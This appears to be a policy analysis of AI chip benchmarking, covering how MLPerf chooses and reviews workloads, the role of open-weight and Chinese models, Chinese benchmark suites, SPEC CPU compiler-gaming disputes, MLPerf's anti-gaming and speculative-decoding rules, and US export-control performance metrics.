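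This timetable explains most of the eight or nine months that MLPerf Inference takes to adopt a new language model. Results appear almost four weeks after submission, so the whole procedure takes about 32 weeks, or a little over seven months. The group must therefore have chosen its models soon after their release. Because the inference group freezes its models 14 weeks before submission instead of 20, a model could in theory be as little as 18 weeks old when its first results appear.

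Working groups don't always keep to the limit of two new tests. Kanter counts five new models in version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference, from April 2026. According to taekim, Frank Han, who co-chairs the inference group, called that round the suite's most significant revision yet. Either MLCommons has raised the limit since 2024 or the group set it aside because the field had changed so much.

### How competitors judge one another's results

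After organizations submit results, a review committee decides whether each result follows the rules. The committee has no role in choosing workloads. Its members are a representative of each submitter, the working group's chairs and two MLCommons officers.

During the review, submitters can inspect all results and all code, while the public sees neither. Each submitter must check at least one other entry. To assign these checks, MLCommons ranks submitters by their number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking. A submitter who finds a violation files an objection that cites the lines of code and the rule. The submitter of the challenged entry can then fix the problem or dispute the objection before the committee. The committee may accept an error that changes performance by less than 2% if the submitter corrects it in later rounds.

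The committee aims for what the rules call "grudging consensus" and votes when it fails to reach one. Every submitting organization has one vote, which it casts openly. The chairs and officers who don't submit results vote only to break a tie, and if none of them can, a random number generator breaks it. A choice between two options needs a simple majority. With more options, the committee compares them in pairs, and an option that beats each of the others wins. If no option does, the one whose worst defeat was the narrowest wins.

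The rules allow companies to vote on their own results, citing a "balance of interests" because each member's competitors also have a stake. This works only if the interests are balanced, which the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference makes doubtful. Nvidia and the 14 partners it lists as entering systems with its chips made up 15 of the 24 submitters. If they voted together, they would have more than the 13 votes needed for a simple majority, but one fewer than the 16 (two-thirds) needed to exclude an entry as deceptive or to depart from the rules altogether.

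These 15 organizations can't be counted on to vote together. Google designs chips that compete with Nvidia's, and at least two of AMD's nine partners in that round must also have entered Nvidia systems, because there were too few other submitters. But Nvidia can see how server makers that depend on it for supplies vote. Outsiders can't check whether this matters, because the committee keeps its deliberations and votes confidential and its decisions set no precedents.

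After publication, any member can still object to a result. A panel of at least four MLPerf chairs screens the objection and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest. This is the only stage at which the rules exclude interested parties.

### Where companies influence the choice

Task forces do most of the detailed work, and Kanter names the people who built the new tests for version 6.0 of MLPerf Inference:

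| Test | Employers of the people named |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, and the interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 | Nvidia (3, including the chair), AMD (1) |
| Qwen3-VL, images and text | Nvidia (2, including the chair), Shopify (1) |
| Text to video | Nvidia (1) and Krai (1), both as chairs |
| DLRMv3, recommendations | Meta (1, chair) |
| YOLOv11, object detection on edge machines | Dell (1, chair), AMD (1) |

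Nvidia employs six of these 12 people and chaired or co-chaired the task forces for all three generative workloads. Shopify and Meta, by contrast, did not submit results in that round, and they use such models in their own businesses. Shopify also contributed the dataset for its test. But Meta designs some accelerators of its own, so it isn't purely a customer.

The leadership is more evenly spread among companies. Hodak of AMD and Han of Dell chair the inference group. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* lists one chair from Meta and one from Nvidia for the training group. The consortium's president, Peter Mattson, is an engineer at Google, according to MLCommons.

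Companies also write the reference code. The code for the Llama 3.1 405B training test uses NeMo, Nvidia's training software, and the code for GPT-OSS 20B uses AMD's Primus, which runs on both makers' chips. Writing the code gives a company a head start, because the task force starts eight weeks before the code is complete. It doesn't directly make the company's results faster than its competitors', since they may rewrite the code for their own hardware.

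Whoever writes the code also tends to choose the settings. MLCommons says the task force for GPT-OSS 20B picked the target loss after many trial runs on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200. Submitters may change only three settings: the batch size, the learning rate and how gradually the learning rate rises at the start. A third maker whose chip rounds numbers slightly differently would have to reach a target that its rivals had already found they could reach comfortably on their own chips.

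Membership determines who may vote on workloads. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, as of October 2025 a company with 500 or more employees paid $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 initiation fee, and a smaller company paid $18,000 a year plus an $18,000 initiation fee. Academics joined for free and could vote. Government bodies and nonprofits paid the same fees as companies but joined as observers without a vote. A regulator could therefore attend meetings and work on a test, but the companies it regulates would decide whether to adopt it.

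### The need for open weights

The 2024 rules don't require a model's weights to be public, but every submitter in the closed division must run an equivalent model and so needs the weights. In practice, this rules out the strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If OpenAI lent MLCommons a secret model for testing, two dozen organizations, including Google, would have to receive its weights.

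A developer could instead publish only the model's dimensions and let submitters fill the model with random weights. But random weights would change the load on the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and submitters could not show that a low-precision version still gives good answers.

MLCommons is therefore left with open-weight models, and many of the newest come from China:

| Suite | Chinese models | American models |
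|---|---|---|
| Training v6.1 | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5 397B | GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 70B |
| Inference v6.1 | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-VL | GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 2 70B |
| Endpoints v1.0, agent tests | Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | none |

The table leaves out recommendation and pure image models. The language models from China are mostly newer than the others and include the largest model in each suite.

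This selection represents work on open models, but it is uncertain whether it also represents closed models, whose designs are secret. Two equally capable models can load a chip very differently if one has a more compact cache or sends each token to fewer experts. The largest private systems would matter most for a treaty, but the open-weights constraint keeps them out of the suite.

### Chinese chips in MLPerf

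Chinese accelerators did appear in earlier rounds:

| Round | Submitter | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Training, July 2020 | Shenzhen Institutes | Huawei Ascend 910 |
| Training v1.0, June 2021 | Peng Cheng Laboratory | 64 Huawei Ascend 910s |
| Inference v2.1, September 2022 | Biren | BR104 |
| Inference v2.1, September 2022 | Moffett AI | its own accelerators |

AIwire (2020) reports that the Shenzhen entries covered several categories. TechInsights mentions only the test on ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. In that test, a cluster of 512 Ascend 910s was 32% faster than a similar cluster of Nvidia V100s. AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (2021) reports the next year's entry. In both years, the entries came from research institutes, not from Huawei itself.

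Biren, a Shanghai startup, was an MLCommons member by August 2022, according to AIwire (2022). Its BR104 beat Nvidia's A100 on both tests it entered while drawing less power, as TechInsights' *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* reports. But the suite had six tests, and Nvidia's newer H100 was faster still. MLCommons (2022) also lists Alibaba and the Chinese server makers H3C, Inspur and Nettrix as submitters in the same round. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware* found Alibaba's Yitian 710, a general-purpose processor, in the open division.

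More recent lists of submitters do not include Huawei, Biren or any other Chinese maker of AI accelerators. These are the MLCommons lists for the training rounds of June 2025, with 20 submitters (MLCommons, 2025), and June 2026, with 24, and Kanter's list for the inference round of April 2026. For the inference round of September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu mentions only chips from AMD, Nvidia and Intel.

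American export rules are one reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of organizations to which American companies may not export most controlled technology without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. BIS says the licence requirement covers most items subject to its regulations and also applies to Huawei's affiliates outside the United States.

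MLCommons, based in San Francisco, has adapted its membership rules to the list. In April 2024, it let listed organizations become members but barred them from "closed activities", which included non-public reviews of benchmark results, chairing a working group and serving on the board (*Join Our Community*). Every MLPerf result goes through a non-public review in which all submitters must take part. The rule therefore appears to have kept Huawei from submitting results, although the company could still join most discussions about workloads.

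By October 2025, listed organizations could take part only in "Open Initiatives". MLCommons doesn't define the term on its membership page, but it limits the training and inference groups there to members and affiliates, while anyone can join groups such as Storage and Automotive. If the term means the groups anyone can join, Huawei can no longer help choose the workloads either.

The Entity List can't be the whole explanation, because both Ascend entries came after Huawei's listing. An unlisted organization that owned Ascend chips might therefore still be able to enter them. Biren's case is simpler, since BIS added it to the list in October 2023, a year after its MLPerf debut. Chinese makers may also see less benefit in these results now that export controls and pressure from Beijing limit Nvidia's sales in China. A buyer who must choose among domestic chips has little use for a comparison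 with Nvidia's GB300.

### Suites from China and the ITU

Chinese researchers and standards bodies began writing suites while Chinese chips were still appearing in MLPerf:

| Suite | Who is behind it | Workloads | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBench Training 1.1 | BenchCouncil, with 17 companies | 19 tasks from internet services | 2021 |
| AIPerf | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Tsinghua University and others | automated search for a better image-recognition model | 2020 |
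| AISBench | Chinese standards bodies and companies | training and inference on AI servers | underlying standard from 2021 |
| Recommendation F.748.18 | International Telecommunication Union | reference workloads in an appendix | December 2022 |

BenchCouncil grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Like MLPerf, its AIBench suite uses fixed models and quality targets. Its designers surveyed mostly Chinese internet companies, so the suite had a national slant of its own, but it was biased towards users of chips rather than makers.

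AIPerf runs a program that generates variants of an image-recognition network, trains them and keeps the better ones. A larger computer tries more variants, so the same test suits systems of very different sizes. An MLPerf training test, by contrast, ends when one model reaches its target. AIPerf's score is the number of operations per second, which the designers calculate from the structure of each network.

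AIPerf's published results show how much the configuration affects scores. A system with 4,096 Ascend 910s scored 194.5 quadrillion operations per second, or about 47 trillion per chip. A system with 32 of Nvidia's T4 chips scored 56.1 trillion, or about 1.8 trillion per chip. The Ascend's score per chip was therefore about 27 times the T4's, although its 16-bit peak is only about four times as high. The T4s probably ran in 32-bit format, where their peak is about 8 trillion, roughly 1/32 of the Ascend's 16-bit peak. AIPerf's designers wanted to show that the test worked at different scales, not to compare the two chips, but anyone who used these scores as ratings would undervalue the T4 several times over.

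AISBench is a set of test programs for AI servers. It implements a Chinese industry standard, T/CESA 1169-2021, and a related international one, IEEE 2937. Huawei distributed an early version with the development tools for its Ascend chips. Later versions also measure the performance of language models run as services, including time to first token and time per output token. AISBench is the closest Chinese counterpart to MLPerf Inference in what it measures, but it has no comparable public record of rival makers checking one another's entries.

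The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members include China and the United States, publishes voluntary standards called Recommendations. One of these, F.748.18, covers the principles, workloads and metrics for testing AI computing power. Its appendices cover how to count operations per second and which settings are fixed or customizable. AIPerf treats both subjects similarly, so it and F.748.18 probably have a common origin.

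An ITU standard has a political advantage over MLPerf, because states as well as companies take part in the ITU and no member is barred by another country's export rules. But the December 2022 edition is dated, since it came out within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, long before reasoning models or coding agents existed. AIBench 1.1 and the original AIPerf are older still. A Chinese negotiator who proposed any of these three today would be offering a less current test than MLPerf, which American companies maintain, even though MLCommons now fills much of its suite with Chinese models.

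### Would a suite favour the chips of those who chose it?

A committee can produce a biased suite without anyone cheating. Engineers know their own customers' work best, develop tests on the chips they have, and lose interest in proposed tests that run badly on those chips. Nvidia's record could be read as evidence of such bias. Nvidia says it took 291 first places in MLPerf between 2018 and April 2026, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. Koparkar adds that only Nvidia's platform had results on every test in the training round of November 2026.

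But the count includes tests in which Nvidia had little or no competition, and a maker with faster chips would win most tests even in a fair suite. It is more useful to ask whether a committee from the other side would have made a particular choice differently.

**Number formats.** MLPerf Training allows low-precision arithmetic, and NVIDIA was the only chipmaker with 4-bit results in the November 2025 round. Its Blackwell chips do twice as many operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, and Blackwell Ultra does three times as many. Since 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit, Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak.

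Suppose a rival chip has the same 16-bit peak but no faster format that is suitable for training. The original Ascend 910 was roughly in this position, because its 8-bit mode used integers, which developers rarely train with. If the rules allowed only 16-bit arithmetic, the two chips would be equal. If all the arithmetic could run in 4 bits, Blackwell Ultra would be six times as fast. A more realistic case is that some layers need higher precision. If 4-bit arithmetic could replace 70% of the 16-bit work, the ratio would be

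1 / (0.3 + 0.7 / 6) = 2.4

The rule on number formats alone would therefore change the rating by a factor of 2.4. A Chinese committee in 2025 would have had good reason to insist on 16-bit formats.

MLCommons has a good answer to this objection. A fixed accuracy target lets each maker use whatever format suits its chip, while a fixed format would penalize makers that have developed a better one. Biren's BR100, for instance, has its own unusual 24-bit format, according to AIwire. Huawei has announced 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats for its Ascend 950 series, so the objection may matter less for newer chips.

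The answer is weaker if few developers train in 4 bits, because the test then measures a speed that most work doesn't benefit from. A survey of how developers train would be better evidence than an argument between chipmakers.

The mixture-of-experts training tests of 2026 use sparse models, which may put Huawei at a disadvantage. The Ascend 910's published successes were on dense models, and researchers at Renmin University found Ascend chips better suited to dense algorithms, according to South China Morning Post's *Amid US restrictions, research points to new opportunities*. Mixture-of-experts models also rely heavily on the links between chips, where Nvidia was ahead.

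The Renmin finding applies less to these models than its wording suggests, because each expert that a token uses performs an ordinary dense multiplication. A Chinese committee would almost certainly have made the same choice as MLCommons, which was, if anything, slow to follow Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, all use the design for their leading models, and Huawei has trained a large model of this kind on its own chips.

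The more lasting influence may come from the models' developers, who don't sit on the committee. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and limited how many servers each token could visit so that traffic between servers wouldn't hold up training. By adopting V3, MLCommons chose a Chinese model that suits Nvidia's servers, but later models may suit other hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main software tools at the end of September 2026. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps 2027. DeepSeek would then have good reason to choose dimensions and number formats that run well on Ascend chips, and a future MLPerf round could adopt them along with the model.

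Whether a workload favours a country also depends on the purpose of the rating, since a state under a computing cap would want low scores for its own chips. TechInsights puts the Ascend 910's peak performance, about twice the V100's, within 20% of the A100's. In Huawei's own tests, however, a single chip was only 9% faster than a V100 at training ResNet-50 and about 25% faster on BERT. A thousand Ascend 910s would count as about 2,000 V100s by peak performance, 1,250 by BERT and 1,090 by ResNet-50. China would therefore prefer the ResNet-50 rating when negotiating a cap, although Huawei would prefer to cite peak performance when selling the chips.

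## Software tuned to the test: SPEC CPU and MLPerf

Makers can design a chip to do well on a particular metric, but it is quicker and cheaper to change the software that runs on it. Some software changes benefit every user, while others raise only the score. Tuning falls roughly into three kinds:

- General optimization speeds up all similar work. For example, a developer can fuse two kernels (small programs that run on the chip) so that the chip no longer writes results to memory between them. Almost any language model gains from this.
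- Test-specific optimization speeds up only the tested model or program. A submitter could, for instance, train part of a system on the benchmark's own questions, so that it answers those faster and others no faster.
- Test detection makes the software behave differently when it recognizes a benchmark. A compiler could look for the name of a benchmark's source file and substitute code that an engineer wrote by hand.

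Outsiders have trouble telling these apart because they see that a score has risen but not which change raised it. Even if they identify the change, they would have to test it on a lot of other software to find out how widely it helps.

### Intel's compiler and SPEC CPU 2017

The best-known recent dispute concerns SPEC CPU, a set of benchmark suites for ordinary processors. Its publisher, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), is a nonprofit with more than 120 members, including most large chipmakers. The suites consist mainly of real programs, supplied as source code. The tester uses a compiler to turn this code into machine instructions, so the score depends on the compiler as well as the processor.

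In February 2024, SPEC added a note to many published SPEC CPU 2017 results for Intel processors. ServeTheHome first reported this in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) and raised its count to over 2,500 a day later in *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives a count of more than 2,600. All three counts are approximate, and SPEC's note gives no total.

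In its note on a result from June 2023, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change of narrow applicability. The note concerns one program, xalancbmk, which is in both the throughput suite (as 523.xalancbmk_r) and the speed suite (as 623.xalancbmk_s). *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark (June 2016 Development Kit)* (Colp, Amaral and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program comes from Xalan-C++, which transforms XML documents. SPEC did not describe the compiler's change. It refused to publish further results that used the change, but left the old ones, which Tom's Hardware calls effectively invalid, in its public database.

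TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* passes on an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9% for speed and about 4% for throughput. Each score is the geometric mean of ten programs, so one can work out how much faster xalancbmk itself must have become:

gain on one program = (gain in the overall score)¹⁰

This gives 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4 times, in the speed suite and 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.5 times, in the throughput suite.

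ServeTheHome's comparison of two servers also supports this. One had Intel's Xeon 8490H processors and the affected compiler, and the other had the newer, slightly faster Xeon 8580 and a later compiler. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

How the optimization came to light is less clear. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, says an internal audit at SPEC found it. The note doesn't mention an audit, and neither SPEC nor Intel immediately answered TechRadar's questions. According to Tom's Hardware, compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 contained the optimization. ServeTheHome found no notes on results from version 2023.2.3 and suspects that SPEC found the problem well before adding the notes. For about seven months, anyone using the June 2023 result to choose a server had no warning.

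Most of the affected results are for Intel's fourth-generation Xeons. ServeTheHome saw no AMD results among them, probably because few testers would use Intel's compiler on an AMD processor. The optimization therefore distorted comparisons between Intel and AMD, as well as Intel's own scores.

SPEC based its decision on rule 1.4. In SPEC's (2020) version, an optimization must improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suite. The vendor must also document, support and recommend it for such a class, and the tester must be able to make a credible public claim that real applications may benefit. SPEC conceded there that the line between legitimate and benchmark-only optimizations is sometimes hard to draw. The rule doesn't specify how large the class must be or how much its performance must improve. Xalan is a real program, so an optimization for its code could in principle help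 other XML software.

### Base and peak results

SPEC permits two levels of tuning. For a base result, the tester compiles all programs in a suite that are written in the same language with the same settings. For a peak result, the tester may choose the best settings for each program.

Peak also allows feedback-directed optimization, in which the tester compiles a program, runs it on a training input, records which parts of the code run most, and compiles it again with that information. The timed run uses different input. Base rules forbid feedback-directed optimization, along with settings that make the compiler assume something about the program that it can't check.

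SPEC requires a base score with any published result, while a peak score is optional. The base score is meant to represent users who care about speed but won't tune each program, and the peak score is meant to represent users who will. Neither level would have automatically excluded Intel's optimization, because a compiler can treat one program specially even when the tester uses the same settings for all of them.

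MLPerf has no equivalent of SPEC CPU's separate base and peak scores. Its closed division is closer to peak, since submitters can tune every test separately. A base score for accelerators would require all the models to run on one public version of the software with common settings. This score would help a buyer without a large engineering team, but would underestimate the performance a state with many engineers could get from its chips.

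Permitted software choices can affect a score much more than the optimization SPEC banned. Intel advertises up to 73% higher integer throughput on its Xeon 6980P with its 2026 compiler than with GCC 8, an open-source compiler from 2018, run at a moderate setting. Intel picked a weak baseline for this comparison. SPEC wrote its rules on the assumption that testers want high scores, but an owner who wanted a low rating could use a similarly weak setup without breaking a rule against excessive tuning.

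### What SPEC CPU 2026 changed

SPEC (2026) released a new edition on 5 May 2026, with 52 benchmarks, up from 43. They come from 38 applications, which the committee chose from more than 70 candidates. According to ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers*, about three-quarters of the benchmarks are new and the rest have heavily revised workloads. Tuning specific to the old programs therefore lost most of its value.

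Starting three months after the announcement, anyone submitting a 2017 result to SPEC's website also had to submit a 2026 result, and SPEC planned to stop accepting 2017 results after six months. Systems with both scores could link the two editions, but SPEC offers no conversion formula and expects the correlation to be far from perfect.

The new rules also replace the general wording of rule 1.4 with an explicit ban on "benchmark specials", meaning methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark that they don't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. SPEC decides disputed cases as follows:

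1. Test A identifies a special. A method fails if it reacts to a SPEC file name or similar marker, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
2. Test B clears a method. Someone must show that it speeds up at least one independent real-world program, or a piece of one, by more than 1.75%. They compare the median of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off.
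3. If a method meets the conditions of both tests or of neither, the committee weighs further evidence. It counts against a method if its conditions are too specific for any real program to meet. It counts in the method's favour if it works on very different code, or if the developers of an open-source compiler have accepted it.

The 1.75% threshold gives vendors something definite to prove, but it is low. A method that made a benchmark 2.4 times as fast could pass test B by making part of one other program 2% faster, and the method would be legal if nobody could show that it depended on the benchmark. Given SPEC's finding about prior knowledge, Intel's optimization would probably have met the conditions of test A. If Intel had then found another program that gained 2%, the committee would have had to use its judgement.

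SPEC also introduced a reporting category for open-source compilers. Outsiders can read such a compiler's code, but reading it doesn't always explain the compiler's results. In the week of the launch, ServeTheHome compared versions 20 and 22 of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, on three computers. Most integer programs barely changed, but sealcrypto, which runs queries on encrypted data, became much faster. The third column of the table shows how much sealcrypto alone would raise the geometric mean of the suite's 14 programs.

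| Processor or system | Gain on sealcrypto | Effect on the overall score | Measured overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core Ultra 9 285HX | 63% | 3.6% | 3.9–4.0% |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 90% | 4.7% | 5.0–5.7% |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 129% | 6.1% | 5.9–6.5% |

Nearly all of the overall gain came from one program, much as in the Intel case. ServeTheHome did not accuse anyone of cheating, and couldn't determine which of LLVM's dozens of improvements was responsible. LLVM 22 was available when the suite came out, but that doesn't rule out tuning, because chipmakers that contribute to LLVM also sit on SPEC's committee and knew the programs in advance. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether a general improvement happened to help this program or an optimization was written for the benchmark.

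SPEC still has no independent auditor. Testers may publish results without SPEC's review, but any member can then demand the complete result file, and SPEC must make it available to interested members within ten working days.

### MLPerf's rules against gaming

MLPerf had rules against gaming from the start. The inference rules that MLPerf (2019) drafted for its first round include four main safeguards:

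- Systems may not detect a benchmark and behave differently for it.
- The software may not contain any information about the content of the test data.
- Submitters learn the random seed only a week before the deadline. The seed is a starting number that determines which inputs the load generator picks, so submitters have little time to tune to a particular sequence.
- Submitters must publish their code, and a result that others can't replicate is invalid.

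The rules also prohibit systems from storing answers for reuse, merging identical requests, or using knowledge of the load generator to predict quiet periods. For quantization, the conversion of a model's weights to a format with fewer bits, the description of the conversion method must be much smaller than the weights it produces. Otherwise a submitter could hide a whole set of retrained weights in the description.

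Within these limits, submitters can write new kernels, choose a different number format for each operation, and replace exact functions with approximations, as long as the model stays accurate enough. Unlike SPEC, MLPerf did not require an optimization to help anything outside the suite. A kernel that works only for the exact dimensions of the tested model would break SPEC's principle but is legal under MLPerf's rules if it contains no information about the test data.

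MLPerf checks some of the bans with compliance tests, two of which it required for ResNet-50. TEST01 checks that answers given during the timed run match those from the accuracy run. TEST04 sends the same input repeatedly to detect stored answers, since a system that reuses them would speed up suspiciously. Neither test can detect a kernel that suits only one model, so MLPerf relies on people reading the code to find one. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) says an auditor may examine anything suspicious, even if it isn't on the checklist.

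Published code makes results easier to reproduce. Microsoft engineer Mark Gitau reports that the company's Azure cloud came within 1% of the best submitters on Llama 3.1 405B in MLPerf version 5.1, and gives step-by-step instructions for repeating the run. This is good evidence that such speeds are real on that model, but it doesn't show how fast the same software would run a different model.

### Limits on speculative decoding

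Version 6.0 needed a new rule because it allowed speculative decoding for the first time. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass instead of one pass per token, which saves memory traffic. The system keeps the predictions before the first mistake and adds one token from the main model.

The speed depends on how often the guesses are right. If the system drafts three tokens and each has an independent chance p of being right, the average yield is

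tokens per pass = 1 + p + p² + p³

With p = 0.7 this is about 2.5 tokens, and with p = 0.95 about 3.7. Training the draft model on the benchmark's problems to raise p from 0.7 to 0.95 would therefore make a submission 46% faster. No accuracy test would catch this, because the main model still checks every token, so the answers stay just as good.

MLCommons therefore standardized the method for the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test. All submitters must use the draft component, or "head", that DeepSeek published with the model. They must draft three tokens in a single chain and may not retrain, fine-tune or quantize the head. These limits make the drafted tokens equally good for everyone, so differences in speed come from the chips and the rest of the software.

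Speculative decoding raises throughput enough to justify a strict rule. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* compares Nvidia's B300 chip with and without it at three per-user speeds. Throughput per chip was 1.9 to 3.7 times as high with it, and the gain was largest when the fewest requests ran at once. These figures are interpolated between measured points. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Speculative Decoding* warns against direct comparisons between serving programs because the programs handle accepted guesses differently.

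Allowing speculative decoding can also change which chip is rated faster, even if nobody cheats. On the simple roofline count, an H20 is about 1.2 times as fast as an H100 in decode with 16 simultaneous requests. If each request has three drafted tokens to check plus one new one, the chip processes 64 tokens each time it fetches the weights. This exceeds the H20's ridge point of 37 but is far below the H100's 295, so the H100 becomes about 1.45 times as fast as the H20.

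The rule also prohibits some legitimate tuning, so MLCommons gave up some realism for a fairer comparison. *Introducing SPEED-Bench* (2026) notes that the gain from speculative decoding depends on the data, the system and the serving conditions. A company whose users often ask similar questions could reasonably train a draft model on those questions, and a chip with ample spare compute might run faster with more than three drafted tokens.

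### Software gains on unchanged hardware

Tuning within the rules explains the GB300's gains on DeepSeek-R1 between versions 5.1 and 6.0, which were 2.77-fold in the server scenario and 1.68-fold offline. On the older Llama 3.1 405B test, NVIDIA reports gains of 1.52-fold and 1.21-fold.

NVIDIA attributes the gains on DeepSeek-R1 mainly to two changes. It wrote faster kernels and fused some of them, and it distributed prompts more evenly among groups of chips so that some groups spend less time waiting for others to finish processing long prompts. Both ideas apply to many models, although a particular kernel may not. Nebius, a cloud company, achieved the improved server result, so NVIDIA's customers could get these gains too.

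For the new interactive scenario, NVIDIA spread the experts over more chips, ran prefill and decode on separate chips, and sent each request to the chips that could process it most efficiently. The scenario had no earlier results, so there is no before-and-after comparison for these techniques.

The age of each test may explain part of the difference between the two models. DeepSeek-R1 was new to the suite in version 5.1, while engineers had already tuned their software for Llama 3.1 405B in version 5.0. A first result on a new test may mostly measure how much tuning the software team has done so far.

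Other reported gains combine the effects of software and new hardware. AIwire (2025) reports that the best Llama 2 70B result improved 3.3-fold in the year to version 5.0 and the median doubled, but submitters also had newer chips by then. The Decoder points out that AMD's advertised 3.1-fold gain in version 6.0 came from a new chip generation, so it isn't comparable with Nvidia's figure.

### Do tuned results carry over?

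Fursin and Altunay (2025) write in *Framing AI System Benchmarking as a Learning Task* that users who change the model, software version or hardware can seldom match the heavily tuned results of a few chipmakers without extra work. Their alternative, FlexBench, connects MLPerf's load generator to a vLLM server and lets users change the model or dataset with a few settings. They used it to submit results to MLPerf version 5.0 for models outside the suite, including a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on servers with H100s.

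Fursin and Altunay base the criticism on long experience with MLPerf but give no measurements to support it, such as the speed of a chipmaker's tuned software on one model and then on another. Both work for FlexAI, which develops FlexBench, so they have an interest in the argument.

Nvidia tells users that its ready-made software containers for MLPerf Inference are for benchmarking only and unsuitable for production. SPEC would not accept a compiler with that status, because its rules require production-quality software that the vendor supports. The warning is some evidence that the optimizations are of little use outside the benchmark, but a company might issue it simply to avoid providing security updates and support for benchmark code. The main programs behind Nvidia's version 6.0 results, TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, are open source and meant for general use.

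A direct test would run the old and new software on a model outside the suite as well as on the tested one:

share carried over = (gain on the other model − 1) / (gain on the tested model − 1)

Nobody has published this for a model outside the suite, but Nvidia's figures allow a rough calculation with Llama 3.1 405B as the other model. The share is 0.52 / 1.77, or 29%, in the server scenario and 0.21 / 0.68, or 31%, offline. These shares are probably too low for models that resemble DeepSeek-R1, because Llama is a dense model and had less room for improvement. But Llama was also in the suite and had its own tuning, so an untested dense model might have gained even less.

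Both sides can be right if the tuning techniques carry over to new models but the finished settings do not. Engineers can fuse kernels or balance prompts for almost any model, but they have to redo some of the work each time. A small company that downloads a new model would then get much less than the MLPerf speed at first, as Fursin and Altunay found. A government or AI laboratory that runs one model on thousands of chips has the resources to tune for it, so a tuned result is a better guide to its capacity.

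## Chips designed to an official metric: United States export controls

Export controls give chip makers a reason to want a low score, whereas makers who tune software for SPEC or MLPerf want a high one. A chip above an official limit needs a licence, which the US government usually refuses for China, so a maker who wants to sell there needs a low score and as much useful performance as possible. Officials calculate the score from the chip's design, so the maker can lower it only by changing the chip. Nvidia changed its chips after each of the first two US rules on AI chips.

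### Earlier scores for whole computers

For more than a decade before 2006, officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP counted operations on numbers of any length but gave short numbers less weight:

weight = 1/3 + length in bits / 96

The formula counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 16-bit operation as half. It then added up the processors' performance, with discounts that depended on how the processors were connected.

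In the 1990s, makers of ordinary PC processors added sound and video instructions that do several short operations at once. A processor that does four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation earns 4 × 1/2 = 2 points instead of 1. This doubling fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's complaint, in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), that counting short operations overstated such computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

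CTP also underrated vector supercomputers relative to clusters of cheap processors, although vector computers mattered more for national security. A vector computer applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and on many scientific problems it gets closer to its peak speed than a cluster does. CTP did not account for this difference.

Officials also had to keep raising the limits. The threshold for national-security controls was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it rose to 2,000. By October 2000, exporters could use a general exception for computers of up to 28,000 or 45,000 MTOPS, depending on the destination, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). BIS later admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked a related limit of 500 MTOPS when it raised the others.

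The replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP):

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. A computer with vector processors reached the new limit of 0.75 WT at 0.83 trillion operations per second, while one with other processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

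The change went through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The US Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed the problem in 2004. Wassenaar members received the proposed limit in April 2005 and agreed to it in December, and BIS put the formula into US law in April 2006. Two years is fairly quick for an international revision, but these states were mainly agreeing on what to sell to others, not limiting their own computing.

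To convert some of the lesser limits, BIS found a chip whose CTP equalled the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. For the limit of 6 MTOPS it used Intel's 386 processor, which gave 0.00001 WT. Each conversion relied on a single chip, and another chip with the same CTP could have given a different result.

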